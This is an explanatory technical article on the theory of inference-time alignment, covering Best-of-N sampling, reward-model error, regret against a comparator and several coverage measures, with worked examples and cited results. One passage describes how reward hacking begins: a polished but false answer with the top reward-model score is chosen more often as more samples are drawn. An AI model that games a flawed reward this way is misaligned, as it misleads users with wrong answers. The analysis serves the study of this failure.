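# Coverage coefficients and lower bounds on the samples needed for inference-time alignment

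## What problem do these theorems address?

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates many candidate responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and a selection rule returns one. The best-known rule, Best-of-N sampling, returns the candidate with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) took it as far as 2,048 candidates per prompt, and developers now use it while training frontier models as well as when answering users, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

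That 2025 paper started a line of theory on the limits of any such method. The limits depend on the accuracy of the scores and on how much probability the language model already gives to good responses, which the theory calls coverage.

### The base model and the two rewards

The theory fixes one prompt and treats the language model as a probability distribution over whole responses to it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The theory uses only these response probabilities, so it can treat the base model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as a list of possible responses with a probability beside each. The list is far too long to write down but easy to sample from. Fixing the prompt loses no generality, as Sriraman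 and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, because one can average over prompts at the end.

Each response $y$ has a true reward $r^*(y)$, a number between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$ that measures its quality. Depending on the task, it might represent whether a program passes its tests, whether a proof is correct, or how helpful a person would find the reply. A developer who can check answers directly can keep sampling until one passes. The theory concerns the many tasks where nobody can check answers when choosing among them, so a learned reward model $\hat r$ has to be used in place of $r^*$.

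Reward models are usually trained on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators pick the better of two model-generated responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a scoring function $r$ under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The scoring function is often a pretrained language model whose final layer is replaced with a single numerical output. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

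The resulting scores are useful but far from perfect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one correct response among four, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The best model averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six domains, but scored 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward $r^*$ exists at all, beyond the ranking implied by comparisons, if people only ever supply comparisons. They therefore measure success by how often a response wins. Most of the theory, however, accepts $r^*$ as a working assumption.

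### Best-of-N on a small example

Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils and whether altitude matters, and only four responses are possible. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Response | Base-model probability | True reward | Reward-model score | Probability under Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "100 °C." | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.130 |
| B: "100 °C at sea level, and altitude matters." | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.527 |
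| C: "100 °C at sea level, and lower at altitude, where the air pressure is lower." | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.304 |
| D: a long, polished answer claiming that the boiling point rises with altitude | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.039 |

The reward model is nearly right about A, B and C and completely wrong about D. Best-of-N works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses independently from the base model. The same response may come up more than once.
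2. Compute the reward-model score of each.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

The last column of the table follows from a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$. When no two responses share a score, Best-of-N therefore returns $y$ with probability

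$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

For C and $N = 4$ this gives $0.99^4 - 0.90^4 \approx 0.304$. Drawing four samples more than triples the chance of returning the best answer, but it also roughly quadruples the chance of returning the worst one, which was much lower to begin with.

### Regret against a comparator

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a response drawn from a distribution $\pi$. The base model in the example has $J = 0.51$, and Best-of-4 has $J \approx 0.67$. To judge whether 0.67 is good, the theory sets it against a comparator $\pi^*$, a distribution over responses with high true reward. Regret is the shortfall:

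$$\text{Regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the distribution of the response that the method returns. Against a comparator that always answers C, Best-of-4 has regret of about 0.33. Against a gentler comparator that answers B or C with equal probability, the regret is about 0.13.

The freedom to choose the comparator matters because the single best response in a huge space may have so little probability that no sampling method could find it. A theorem that measured every method against that response would show only that the task is hopeless. Huang and colleagues instead prove guarantees that hold for any comparator, though the guarantees weaken as the comparator puts more probability on responses that the base model seldom produces. A selection rule does not need to know the comparator, which is used only in the analysis.

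### Reward-model error, and where it is measured

No method can keep regret small if the reward model is arbitrarily bad, so the theorems need a number for its quality. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared error on responses drawn from the base model:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

In the example, A contributes nothing, B contributes $0.30 \times 0.1^2 = 0.003$, C contributes 0.0009, and D contributes $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$. The sum is 0.0139, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \approx 0.118$.

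Averaging over the base model's own responses reflects how developers train reward models. Annotators compare responses that the base model generated, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons should be accurate on similar text. Expecting accuracy on every possible string would be much less realistic, since nobody has compared most of them. The assumption is less justified for an off-the-shelf reward model, whose training data may have come from other language models. Malik and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where results could degrade significantly when the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages.

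The price of this definition is that a small $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ says little about rare responses. The average weights each squared error by the response's probability, so one response can be wrong by as much as

$$|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.118$, the score of A can be off by at most 0.15. For D the bound is 1.18, which is wider than the whole reward scale, so D's score could be off by any amount the scale allows. Yet D has the top score, so Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the samples. That happens 4% of the time with 4 samples and 63% of the time with 100. This is how reward hacking begins, in which the true reward falls while the reward-model score keeps rising.

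Mean squared error can also be large when a reward model ranks all responses perfectly. Sriraman and Block observe that doubling every score changes $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ but not which responses Best-of-N chooses. Huang and colleagues concede that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of error, so their bounds may be conservative. They chose it because it is the most common measure in the theory of learning from preferences.

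### What a method may do, and what it costs

The theorems apply to every method limited to sample-and-evaluate access. For a given prompt, such a method can draw $N$ responses from the base model and obtain each one's reward-model score. Huang and colleagues also include each response's probability under the base model in their definition of this access, but Sriraman and Block do not. The method cannot use the internals of either model, guide the base model's text during generation, or access the true reward. A method is more efficient if it needs a smaller $N$.

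The number of queries is a crude measure of computation. It counts a one-line answer the same as a ten-page proof and ignores that a developer can generate many samples in parallel. But this crudeness makes impossibility results provable. Once the rules specify exactly what a method can learn from each query, a mathematician can construct two situations that look the same after $N$ queries but require different answers, so no selection rule can reliably answer correctly in both. Optimization theorists have long used the same approach, counting how often an algorithm must query a function to find its minimum.

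The access model comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which largely the same group released three months before its March 2025 work on Best-of-N. The earlier paper studies "sharpening", in which a language model learns to favor the responses it already scores highest. The learner samples several responses to each of many prompts and observes their probabilities, and its sample complexity is the total number of responses. There is no separate reward model, and in the main results a response's score is its log-probability under the base model. Because this score is itself the objective, the difficulty lies in finding high-scoring responses and training a model to produce them. The 2025 framework narrows the problem to one prompt with no training, and adds an external reward model that may be wrong.

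Earlier analyses of Best-of-N mostly studied how reward grows with distance from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied imperfect reward models in experiments where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They fitted a curve on which gold reward first rises with KL divergence and then falls, but the fit does not guarantee how a new reward model will behave. Beirami and colleagues showed that a common formula for the KL divergence of Best-of-N, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, is only an upper bound. For the boiling-point example with $N = 4$, the formula gives 0.64 and the actual value is 0.52. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*,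 proved under simplifying assumptions that Best-of-N comes close to the best reward attainable at a given KL divergence. Both papers take a single reward as given and do not account for its errors.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) is a partial exception. Its main result is that the gain in reward over the base model is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough under the base model. A further result for Best-of-N lets the reward model differ from the true reward, but it requires a single error bound that holds for every response. In the example, D alone would force that bound to be 1, the full width of the scale. The result is also an upper bound on improvement, so a developer cannot use it to determine how far below the bound a method might fall. KL divergence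 alone cannot supply that information, because the 0.52 above would be the same if D were an excellent answer.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The sample-and-evaluate framework skips the stage of learning from preference data, since Huang and colleagues take the reward model and its error as given.

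### Two separate questions

Some regret can remain even with unlimited computation. With unlimited samples, a method could recover the base-model probabilities and reward-model scores in the table exactly, but it would still have no direct information about the true rewards. If D's true reward were 1, matching its score, the samples and scores would be the same and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ would be smaller. Even knowing that the error is at most 0.118 would therefore not distinguish this case from the original one. A method that avoids D incurs regret if D's true reward is 1, while a method that returns D incurs regret in the original case.

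The other question is how many samples a method needs to reduce its regret to the level it cannot avoid. Even with a perfect reward model, no rule can return C before C is drawn. Four draws include C 31% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes 32 draws. If the base model gave C a probability of one in a million, reaching the same chance would take about three million. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how much probability the base model gives to the responses that the comparator favors.

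## How is a base model's coverage of good responses measured?

To measure how well the base model covers the responses that a comparator favors, the theory compares the two distributions one response at a time, using the density ratio

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the comparator and the base model give the response equally often, and a ratio of 1,000 means that the comparator gives it a thousand times as often. If the comparator always gives one response, with ratio $w$, the base model gives that response with probability $1/w$, or about once in every $w$ draws. Most comparators spread their probability over many responses with different ratios, and researchers have summarized those ratios in several ways.

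### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient, $C$ | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[w(y)]$ | The average density ratio over the comparator's own responses |
| Uniform coverage coefficient, $C_\infty$ | $\max_y w(y)$ | The largest density ratio of any response |
| Tail measure, $\text{Cov}_M$ | $\mathbb{P}_{y \sim \pi^*}[w(y) \ge M]$ | The chance that the comparator gives a response with a ratio of at least $M$ |
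| Excess-mass divergence, $E_M$ | $\sum_y \max\{\pi^*(y) - M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\, 0\}$ | The probability that the comparator loses if its ratio may not exceed $M$ |

All four measures are large when coverage is poor. The two coefficients are single numbers, while $\text{Cov}_M$ and $E_M$ are curves that fall as the threshold $M$ rises. Huang and colleagues state their theorems with $C$ and $C_\infty$, and Sriraman and Block state theirs with $E_M$. $\text{Cov}_M$ comes from *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which calls it the coverage profile and averages it over prompts.

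In the boiling-point example, the base model gives the best answer with probability 0.09. A comparator that always gives that answer has a density ratio of $1/0.09 \approx 11.1$ for that answer and zero for all others, so $C = C_\infty \approx 11.1$. A second comparator gives the best and second-best answers with equal probability. Its ratios are $0.5/0.09 \approx 5.6$ and $0.5/0.30 \approx 1.7$, so $C_\infty \approx 5.6$ and $C \approx 3.6$. Its expected reward is 0.8 instead of 1, and its coverage coefficient $C$ is about two thirds lower.

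The gentler comparator also shows how $\text{Cov}_M$ and $E_M$ differ. With $M = 4$, only the best answer has a ratio above the threshold, and the comparator gives that answer half the time, so $\text{Cov}_4 = 0.5$. If the ratio were capped at 4, the comparator could still give that answer with probability $4 \times 0.09 = 0.36$. $E_4$ is only the probability lost to the cap, $0.5 - 0.36 = 0.14$.

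### How the measures relate

Averaging over the comparator's responses is the same as averaging over the base model's responses with an extra factor of $w$. The coverage coefficient is therefore also $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[w(y)^2]$. Since $w$ averages exactly 1 under the base model, its variance there is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w(y)-1)^2\big] = C - 1.$$

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of it, so their chi-squared equals $\tfrac12(C-1)$, while Sriraman and Block use the standard form, $C-1$. The coefficient $C$ is the same under both conventions, and it equals 1 only when the comparator and the base model coincide.

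The KL divergence from the previous section is the comparator's average of $\log w$. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and an average never exceeds a maximum, so

$$\text{KL} \le \log C \le \log C_\infty.$$

For the gentler comparator the three values are 1.11, 1.28 and 1.71.

A second chain links the curves to the coefficient. Sriraman and Block note that $E_M$ equals $\text{Cov}_M$ minus $M$ times the base model's probability of the same high-ratio responses, so it can never be the larger of the two. Markov's inequality adds that a non-negative quantity with average $C$ reaches $M$ at most a fraction $C/M$ of the time. Together these give

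$$E_M \le \text{Cov}_M \le \frac{C}{M}.$$

For the gentler comparator at $M = 4$, the values are 0.14, 0.5 and 0.9. Once $M$ reaches $C_\infty$, the cap removes nothing and $E_M$ is zero. Huang and colleagues use these facts to translate between measures. A cap set at $C/\varepsilon$ or $C_\infty$, whichever is smaller, removes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparator's probability.

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. A comparator can have a small KL divergence but a large $C$, or a small $C$ but a very large $C_\infty$. The size of these gaps depends on the task.

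### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose that every response is either right or wrong, and that the base model is right with probability $p$. A natural comparator is the base model conditioned on being right, meaning the distribution one would get by sampling repeatedly and keeping only right responses. It multiplies the probability of each right response by $1/p$ and sets every other probability to zero. Every response that it gives therefore has the same density ratio, and

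$$C = C_\infty = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$, so both inequalities in the first chain become equalities. The excess-mass divergence, $E_M = 1 - Mp$, decreases linearly in $M$ and reaches zero at $M = 1/p$. For example, if $p = 0.05$, then $C = 20$, and a cap of $M = 10$ removes half of the comparator's probability.

Among comparators that are always right, the conditioned comparator has the smallest $C$. Suppose the base model gives two right responses, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. The conditioned comparator gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and its coefficient is 20. A comparator that splits its probability evenly between them has ratios of 12.5 and 50, which makes $C$ about 31 and $C_\infty$ 50. Both comparators earn full reward, so the even split only weakens the guarantee. Huang and colleagues write that $C$ and $C_\infty$ coincide for right-or-wrong tasks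 when the comparator is uniform over correct answers. This holds exactly for the conditioned comparator, but it holds for a uniform one only if the base model assigns all correct responses the same probability.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this coincidence likely explains why their experiments, all on right-or-wrong benchmarks, often showed little difference between methods. They expect the coefficients to differ under finer evaluation, such as judging the proof as well as the final answer. But a strict pass-or-fail grade for the proof would still be a right-or-wrong reward, so the coefficients should differ only with scores that allow partial credit.

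### A comparator with a long tail

To separate the two coefficients, Huang and colleagues number the possible responses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the base model probabilities that shrink fourfold at each step:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(i) = \frac{3}{4^i}.$$

The comparator's probabilities shrink only twofold, $\pi^*(i) = 2^{-i}$, up to some position $I$. Beyond $I$ the comparator keeps a constant density ratio of $2^I$. Up to position $I$ the ratio is $2^i/3$, so it doubles (roughly) with each step while the comparator's probability halves. The two effects cancel, and each position contributes exactly one third to the average:

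$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{I} 2^{-i} \cdot \frac{2^i}{3} + 2^{-I} \cdot 2^I = \frac{I}{3} + 1.$$

The last term comes from the responses beyond $I$, which have total probability $2^{-I}$ under the comparator. At $I = 20$, the coverage coefficient $C$ is about 7.7, while $C_\infty = 2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million. Raising $I$ by one doubles $C_\infty$ but adds only 1/3 to $C$. The KL divergence stays near 0.29 however large $I$ becomes, so the two distributions would look similar to a researcher who checked only KL.

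The curves give a fuller picture of the same comparator at $I = 20$:

| Threshold $M$ | $E_M$ | $\text{Cov}_M$ | $C/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0039 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00049 | 0.0077 |

A cap of 100 removes about a quarter of one percent of the comparator's probability, although some of its ratios exceed a million. A guarantee based on $C_\infty$ is needlessly weak here, because it depends on responses that the comparator almost never gives.

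Huang and colleagues argue that the construction resembles real language models, whose probabilities are exponentials of internal scores. If a comparator raises the probability of good responses by an exponential factor, its largest ratio can be exponentially large even when its average ratio is modest. Sriraman and Block also consider a bounded $C_\infty$ unlikely outside right-or-wrong tasks, because models now generate such long responses.

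Long responses can also make $C$ large. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and at each position the base model picks one of two tokens with equal probability while the comparator picks the first one 60% of the time. The coverage coefficient for a single token is only 1.04, but coefficients of independent choices multiply. For the whole response, $C = 1.04^{500}$, or about 330 million, and $C_\infty = 1.2^{500}$ has 40 digits. A typical response from this comparator has a ratio of roughly 24,000, but a small share of responses with much higher ratios raises the average. A comparator that changes every token slightly can therefore have a much larger $C$ than one that changes a few important choices.

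### Why chi-squared appears at all

While $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ describes errors on the base model's responses, comparing a method with $\pi^*$ requires knowing how wrong the reward model is on the comparator's responses. If it badly underrates them, a method that follows its scores will pass them over. Mathematicians call the step from one distribution to the other a change of measure. It begins by rewriting the comparator's average error as an average over the base model:

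$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[|\hat r - r^*|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w \cdot |\hat r - r^*|\big].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to the right-hand side, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[|\hat r - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]} = \sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

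For the gentler boiling-point comparator, the bound is $\sqrt{3.6} \times 0.118 \approx 0.22$, and the actual average error is 0.1. For a comparator that always gives the same response $y$, the coefficient is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the inequality becomes the previous section's limit on single-response errors.

The bound cannot be improved without more information about the errors. If the reward model's error on each response is proportional to $w$, with size $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\, w/\sqrt{C}$, then its root mean square is exactly $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and the comparator's average error is exactly $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, provided the reward scale allows errors that large. Measuring reward models by squared error therefore leads to $C$, and so to chi-squared.

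The coverage factor depends on how error is measured. If we know only the mean absolute error on the base model's responses, the same argument gives a factor of $C_\infty$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$. If a single error bound holds for every possible response, as in Mroueh's result for Best-of-N, no coverage factor is needed.

Sriraman and Block call the assumption of a small chi-squared divergence "somewhat ad hoc" because it follows from the choice of squared error and has no other special justification. They instead judge a reward model by how often it misorders two responses, and the argument for chi-squared doesn't apply to that measure.

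Their case for $E_M$ rests on what sampling can achieve. Imagine a method that knew the comparator exactly and had only to imitate it by choosing among samples from the base model. The number of samples it would need depends on where $E_M$ becomes small, as Adam Block and Yury Polyanskiy proved in 2023. A real method knows less than this imaginary one, so Sriraman and Block regard its performance as a natural benchmark. They also point out that $E_M$ is more general. Many divergences, including KL and chi-squared, have the form $D_f = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = f'(1) = 0$, and for all of them

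$$E_M \le \frac{M \cdot D_f}{f(M)}.$$

A theorem stated with $E_M$ therefore implies a version for each of these divergences, and the $E_M$ version can be much tighter than the chi-squared one. In the geometric example with $M = 100$, the bound $C/M$ is 32 times $E_M$.

The objection is to squared error, because chi-squared follows from it. The two camps also share some tools. Huang and colleagues first bound the regret of Best-of-N using $E_M$, then use the coefficients to get simpler statements. Block is an author of both papers. In practice, a coefficient is a single number that is easy to state, while the $E_M$ curve describes the comparator more accurately but requires a choice of $M$.

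### Where coverage comes from

Theorems about inference-time alignment take the base model's coverage as given. Chen and colleagues ask why a model trained to predict the next token should have good coverage. In their setting, the base model $\hat\pi$ is trained on $n$ prompts with responses drawn from a data distribution $\pi_D$. They write $\text{Cov}_M(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)$ for the tail measure with the data distribution as the comparator.

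This quantity gives both upper and lower bounds on the regret of Best-of-N with a perfectly accurate reward between 0 and 1. If $\text{Cov}_M$ for a task's comparator is at most one half, then $N \ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples reduce the regret to at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$. Conversely, for any model and comparator, there is a binary reward on which the regret is at least $\tfrac12\text{Cov}_{2N}$. The proof uses a reward that is 1 for responses whose ratio is at least $2N$ and 0 for all others. The base model produces responses with reward 1 at most $1/(2N)$ times as often as the comparator does, so the probability that $N$ draws include one is at most half the probability that a single draw from the comparator is one.

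Coverage of the data also carries over to coverage of a task that the data contain. For a task comparator $\pi_T$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Cov}_{M_1}(\pi_T \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le M_2 \cdot \text{Cov}_{M_1/M_2}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \text{Cov}_{M_2}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_D).$$

For example, if a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, we can take $M_2 = 10$. The model's failure to cover the correct responses is then at most ten times its failure to cover the data as a whole. If the data contain almost no correct responses, the inequality gives no useful bound.

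#### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Developers usually track pre-training by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Up to a constant that depends only on the data, this is the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. KL is the mean of the log density ratio, while $\text{Cov}_M$ describes its upper tail. A small mean does limit the tail:

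$$\text{Cov}_M(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\text{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(M/e)} \qquad \text{for } M > e.$$

But the limit is often useless, because guaranteeing a tail measure of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $M$ to be around $\exp(\text{KL}/\varepsilon)$. With a KL divergence of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $e^{100}$. The KL divergence of a whole response also tends to grow with its length $H$. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models where, for any method that must choose a model from the family, the KL divergence can be at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least one quarter.

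KL divergence can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose there are two responses, one with probability 0.001, and the training set contains 500 examples. With probability 0.61, the rare response never appears in the training set, so the model that fits the data best gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. But $\text{Cov}_M$ is still only 0.001 for every $M$ above 1.001, because the rare response is the only one the model misses.

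#### The theorem and its assumptions

The main result of Chen and colleagues generalizes this example. They assume that the training examples are independent, that the set of models under consideration contains the data distribution itself, and that training finds the model in the set with the highest likelihood on the data. Let $K(\alpha)$ be the smallest number of representative distributions such that every model in the set is within $\alpha$ of one of them in log-probability, for all prompts and responses. Then for any $M \ge 8$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

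$$\text{Cov}_M(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log M}\,\inf_{\alpha > 0}\left\{\frac{\log K(\alpha)}{n} + \alpha\right\} + \frac{\log K(c\log M) + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The term with $1/\log M$ reflects how finely one must distinguish the models, and it shrinks as one looks further into the tail. The other term covers rare responses that the training set may have missed. It counts models as different only if their log-probabilities differ by more than $c\log M$, so a large $M$ leaves fewer models to tell apart. Neither term contains the response length explicitly or the largest possible density ratio, both of which appear in comparable bounds on KL.

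The proof works by ruling out models with poor coverage:

1. Suppose that a model gives at least $M$ times too little probability to a sizeable share of responses from the data distribution. With enough examples, a similar share of the training set will show the same failure.
2. On each of those examples the model's log-likelihood is at least $\log M$ below that of the data distribution.
3. The model could make up the loss elsewhere by giving other examples more probability than the data distribution does. But since the examples really came from that distribution, the total gain from this is small with high probability.
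4. The model therefore has a lower likelihood than the data distribution. As the data distribution is in the set, training would not have chosen the model.

Once the model fails on an example by more than a factor of $M$, the size of the failure doesn't affect this argument. It does affect the KL divergence, so a few extreme failures can make KL uninformative.

Response length can still affect coverage in other ways. For a simplified class of language models with a very large number of parameters, Chen and colleagues bound coverage in terms of the number of "pivotal" tokens, which remain hard to predict from the preceding ones. If nearly every token is pivotal, the number of training examples must grow with response length. They also study stochastic gradient descent that makes one pass through the data, updating the model after each example. For some models in the same class, this provably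 gives poor coverage unless the number of updates grows with response length. Normalizing each update by the size of the gradient removes that dependence. They speculate that Adam, the optimizer they use in their experiments, may benefit from a similar effect.

The assumption that the set contains the data distribution is strong. Chen and colleagues give an example where it fails, with two candidate models. The first is slightly wrong on most prompts but never far off on any. The second is exactly right on most prompts but gives far too little probability to some responses on a few rare prompts. Maximum likelihood can pick the second model, even though the first has perfect coverage at the chosen threshold.

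#### Experiments on graph search

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers trained to find a path through a graph from a source to a target. In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. A rule based on odd and even node numbers determined the path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. A hidden property of the graph determined which rule applied, but the models could not learn to detect it during this stage of training.

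As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, while coverage first improved and then got worse. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is correct, which is the accuracy of Best-of-N with a perfect reward. For small $N$, KL and the tail measure predicted Pass@N about equally well, but for large $N$ the tail measure predicted it better.

This can happen when a model has learned both rules but not when each applies. If it follows each rule half the time, its density ratio is 2 on every graph, its KL divergence is 0.69, and it finds the correct path within five samples 97% of the time. If it instead follows the common rule 90% of the time, its cross-entropy falls, its KL divergence drops to 0.33, and its accuracy with one sample rises from 50% to 82%. However, its density ratio on the rarer graphs rises to 10, and its overall success rate with five samples falls to 94%.

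Another experiment varied the number of layers in the graph, and so the length of the answer, from 8 to 24. Most graphs (94%) had only one valid path, while another 5% required a rule too difficult for the models to learn from the available data. The KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the length, but the tail measure did not change. On the difficult graphs a model has to guess between two nodes in half of the layers, so its density ratio is about $2^4$ with 8 layers and $2^{12}$ with 24. The KL divergence rises as this ratio grows, but the tail measure at a moderate threshold depends only on the share of graphs above the threshold, which stays at the same few percent.

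Both tasks were built to produce these effects, and the networks had only a few layers. The experiments show that cross-entropy can improve during ordinary training without coverage improving, but they don't measure how often this happens in large models. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by other researchers in which further training also lowered cross-entropy but made Pass@N worse.

### Can coverage be estimated for a real model?

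For most prompts, nobody can compute $C$. A developer with access to the base model can compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for any response, but the ratio also needs $\pi^*(y)$, and a good comparator depends on the true reward, which is unknown. Chen and colleagues likewise say that neither their own measure, $\text{Cov}_M$, nor KL can be estimated in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. This makes the selection rule proposed by Huang and colleagues hard to tune, since the best value of one setting depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and they acknowledge that both may be unknown.

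However, one can estimate the coefficient of the conditioned comparator where someone can check the answers, and only there. On a benchmark with known answers, for example, one can sample from the base model, measure the share $p$ of right responses, and take $1/p$ as the coefficient. If $n$ samples contain no right response, $p$ is probably below $3/n$ and the coefficient above $n/3$, but the samples give no upper limit on the coefficient.

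In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, the larger model can serve as the comparator. Its probabilities are known, so one can estimate $C$ by sampling from it and averaging the density ratios. This is hard when a few rare responses contribute much of the average. In the geometric example with $I = 20$, a thousand samples from the comparator would usually give about half the true value, because they would seldom include anything much beyond the tenth response. $C_\infty$ is even harder to estimate because the largest ratio may belong to a response that never appears. The tail measure and $E_M$ avoid this problem because each is an average over the comparator's responses of a quantity between 0 and 1 (for $E_M$ it is $\max\{1 - M/w,\, 0\}$). A thousand samples therefore determine either of them to within a few percentage points.

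One can still compare models with each other when the probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each checkpoint and each rival, one counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least $M$ times as much probability as the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way had better Pass@N than those chosen by lowest KL. The tournament ranks the checkpoints but does not measure how many samples any of them would need on a given prompt.

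All of these measures count differently worded responses separately, even if they mean the same thing. For tasks in which only the final answer counts, Chen and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same answer and computing the tail measure on answers. The result is never larger than the original, and it can be much smaller because a base model that rarely writes a particular derivation may often reach the same answer in other ways.

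## How much regret is unavoidable when the reward model is imperfect?

A reward model's error can be up to $\sqrt{C}$ times as large on a comparator's responses as on the base model's. This sets a minimum regret for every selection rule, even with unlimited samples.

### Why more samples do not help

Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$, and a set of responses has total probability 0.01 under the base model. The reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on every response in this set and exactly right on all others, because its mean squared error would be $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.05^2$. In general, the reward model can be wrong by $\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on every response in a set with probability $1/C$.

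Now suppose the reward model gives every response a score of 0.5. The true reward is also 0.5 for every response outside the set, but inside the set the true rewards are either all 1 or all 0. A method receives the same samples, probabilities and scores in both cases, so it returns a response from the set with the same probability $p$.

- If the set is good, a comparator that always answers from it earns 1, while the method earns $0.5 + 0.5p$. The regret is $0.5(1-p)$.
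- If the set is bad, a comparator that never answers from it earns 0.5, while the method earns $0.5 - 0.5p$. The regret is $0.5p$.

Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these regrets is 0.25 or more. Drawing more samples does not change this, because they all have the same score. Checking the true reward of a single response in the set would resolve the uncertainty, but sample-and-evaluate access does not allow that.

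### The general bound

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for every base model. Fix a prompt, a base model and any method with sample-and-evaluate access. Their Proposition 2.3 applies to every $C$ from 16 up to $C_{\max}$, the largest coverage coefficient that any distribution over responses can have. For each such $C$, there are a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most $C$ for which

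$$\text{Regret} \ge \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

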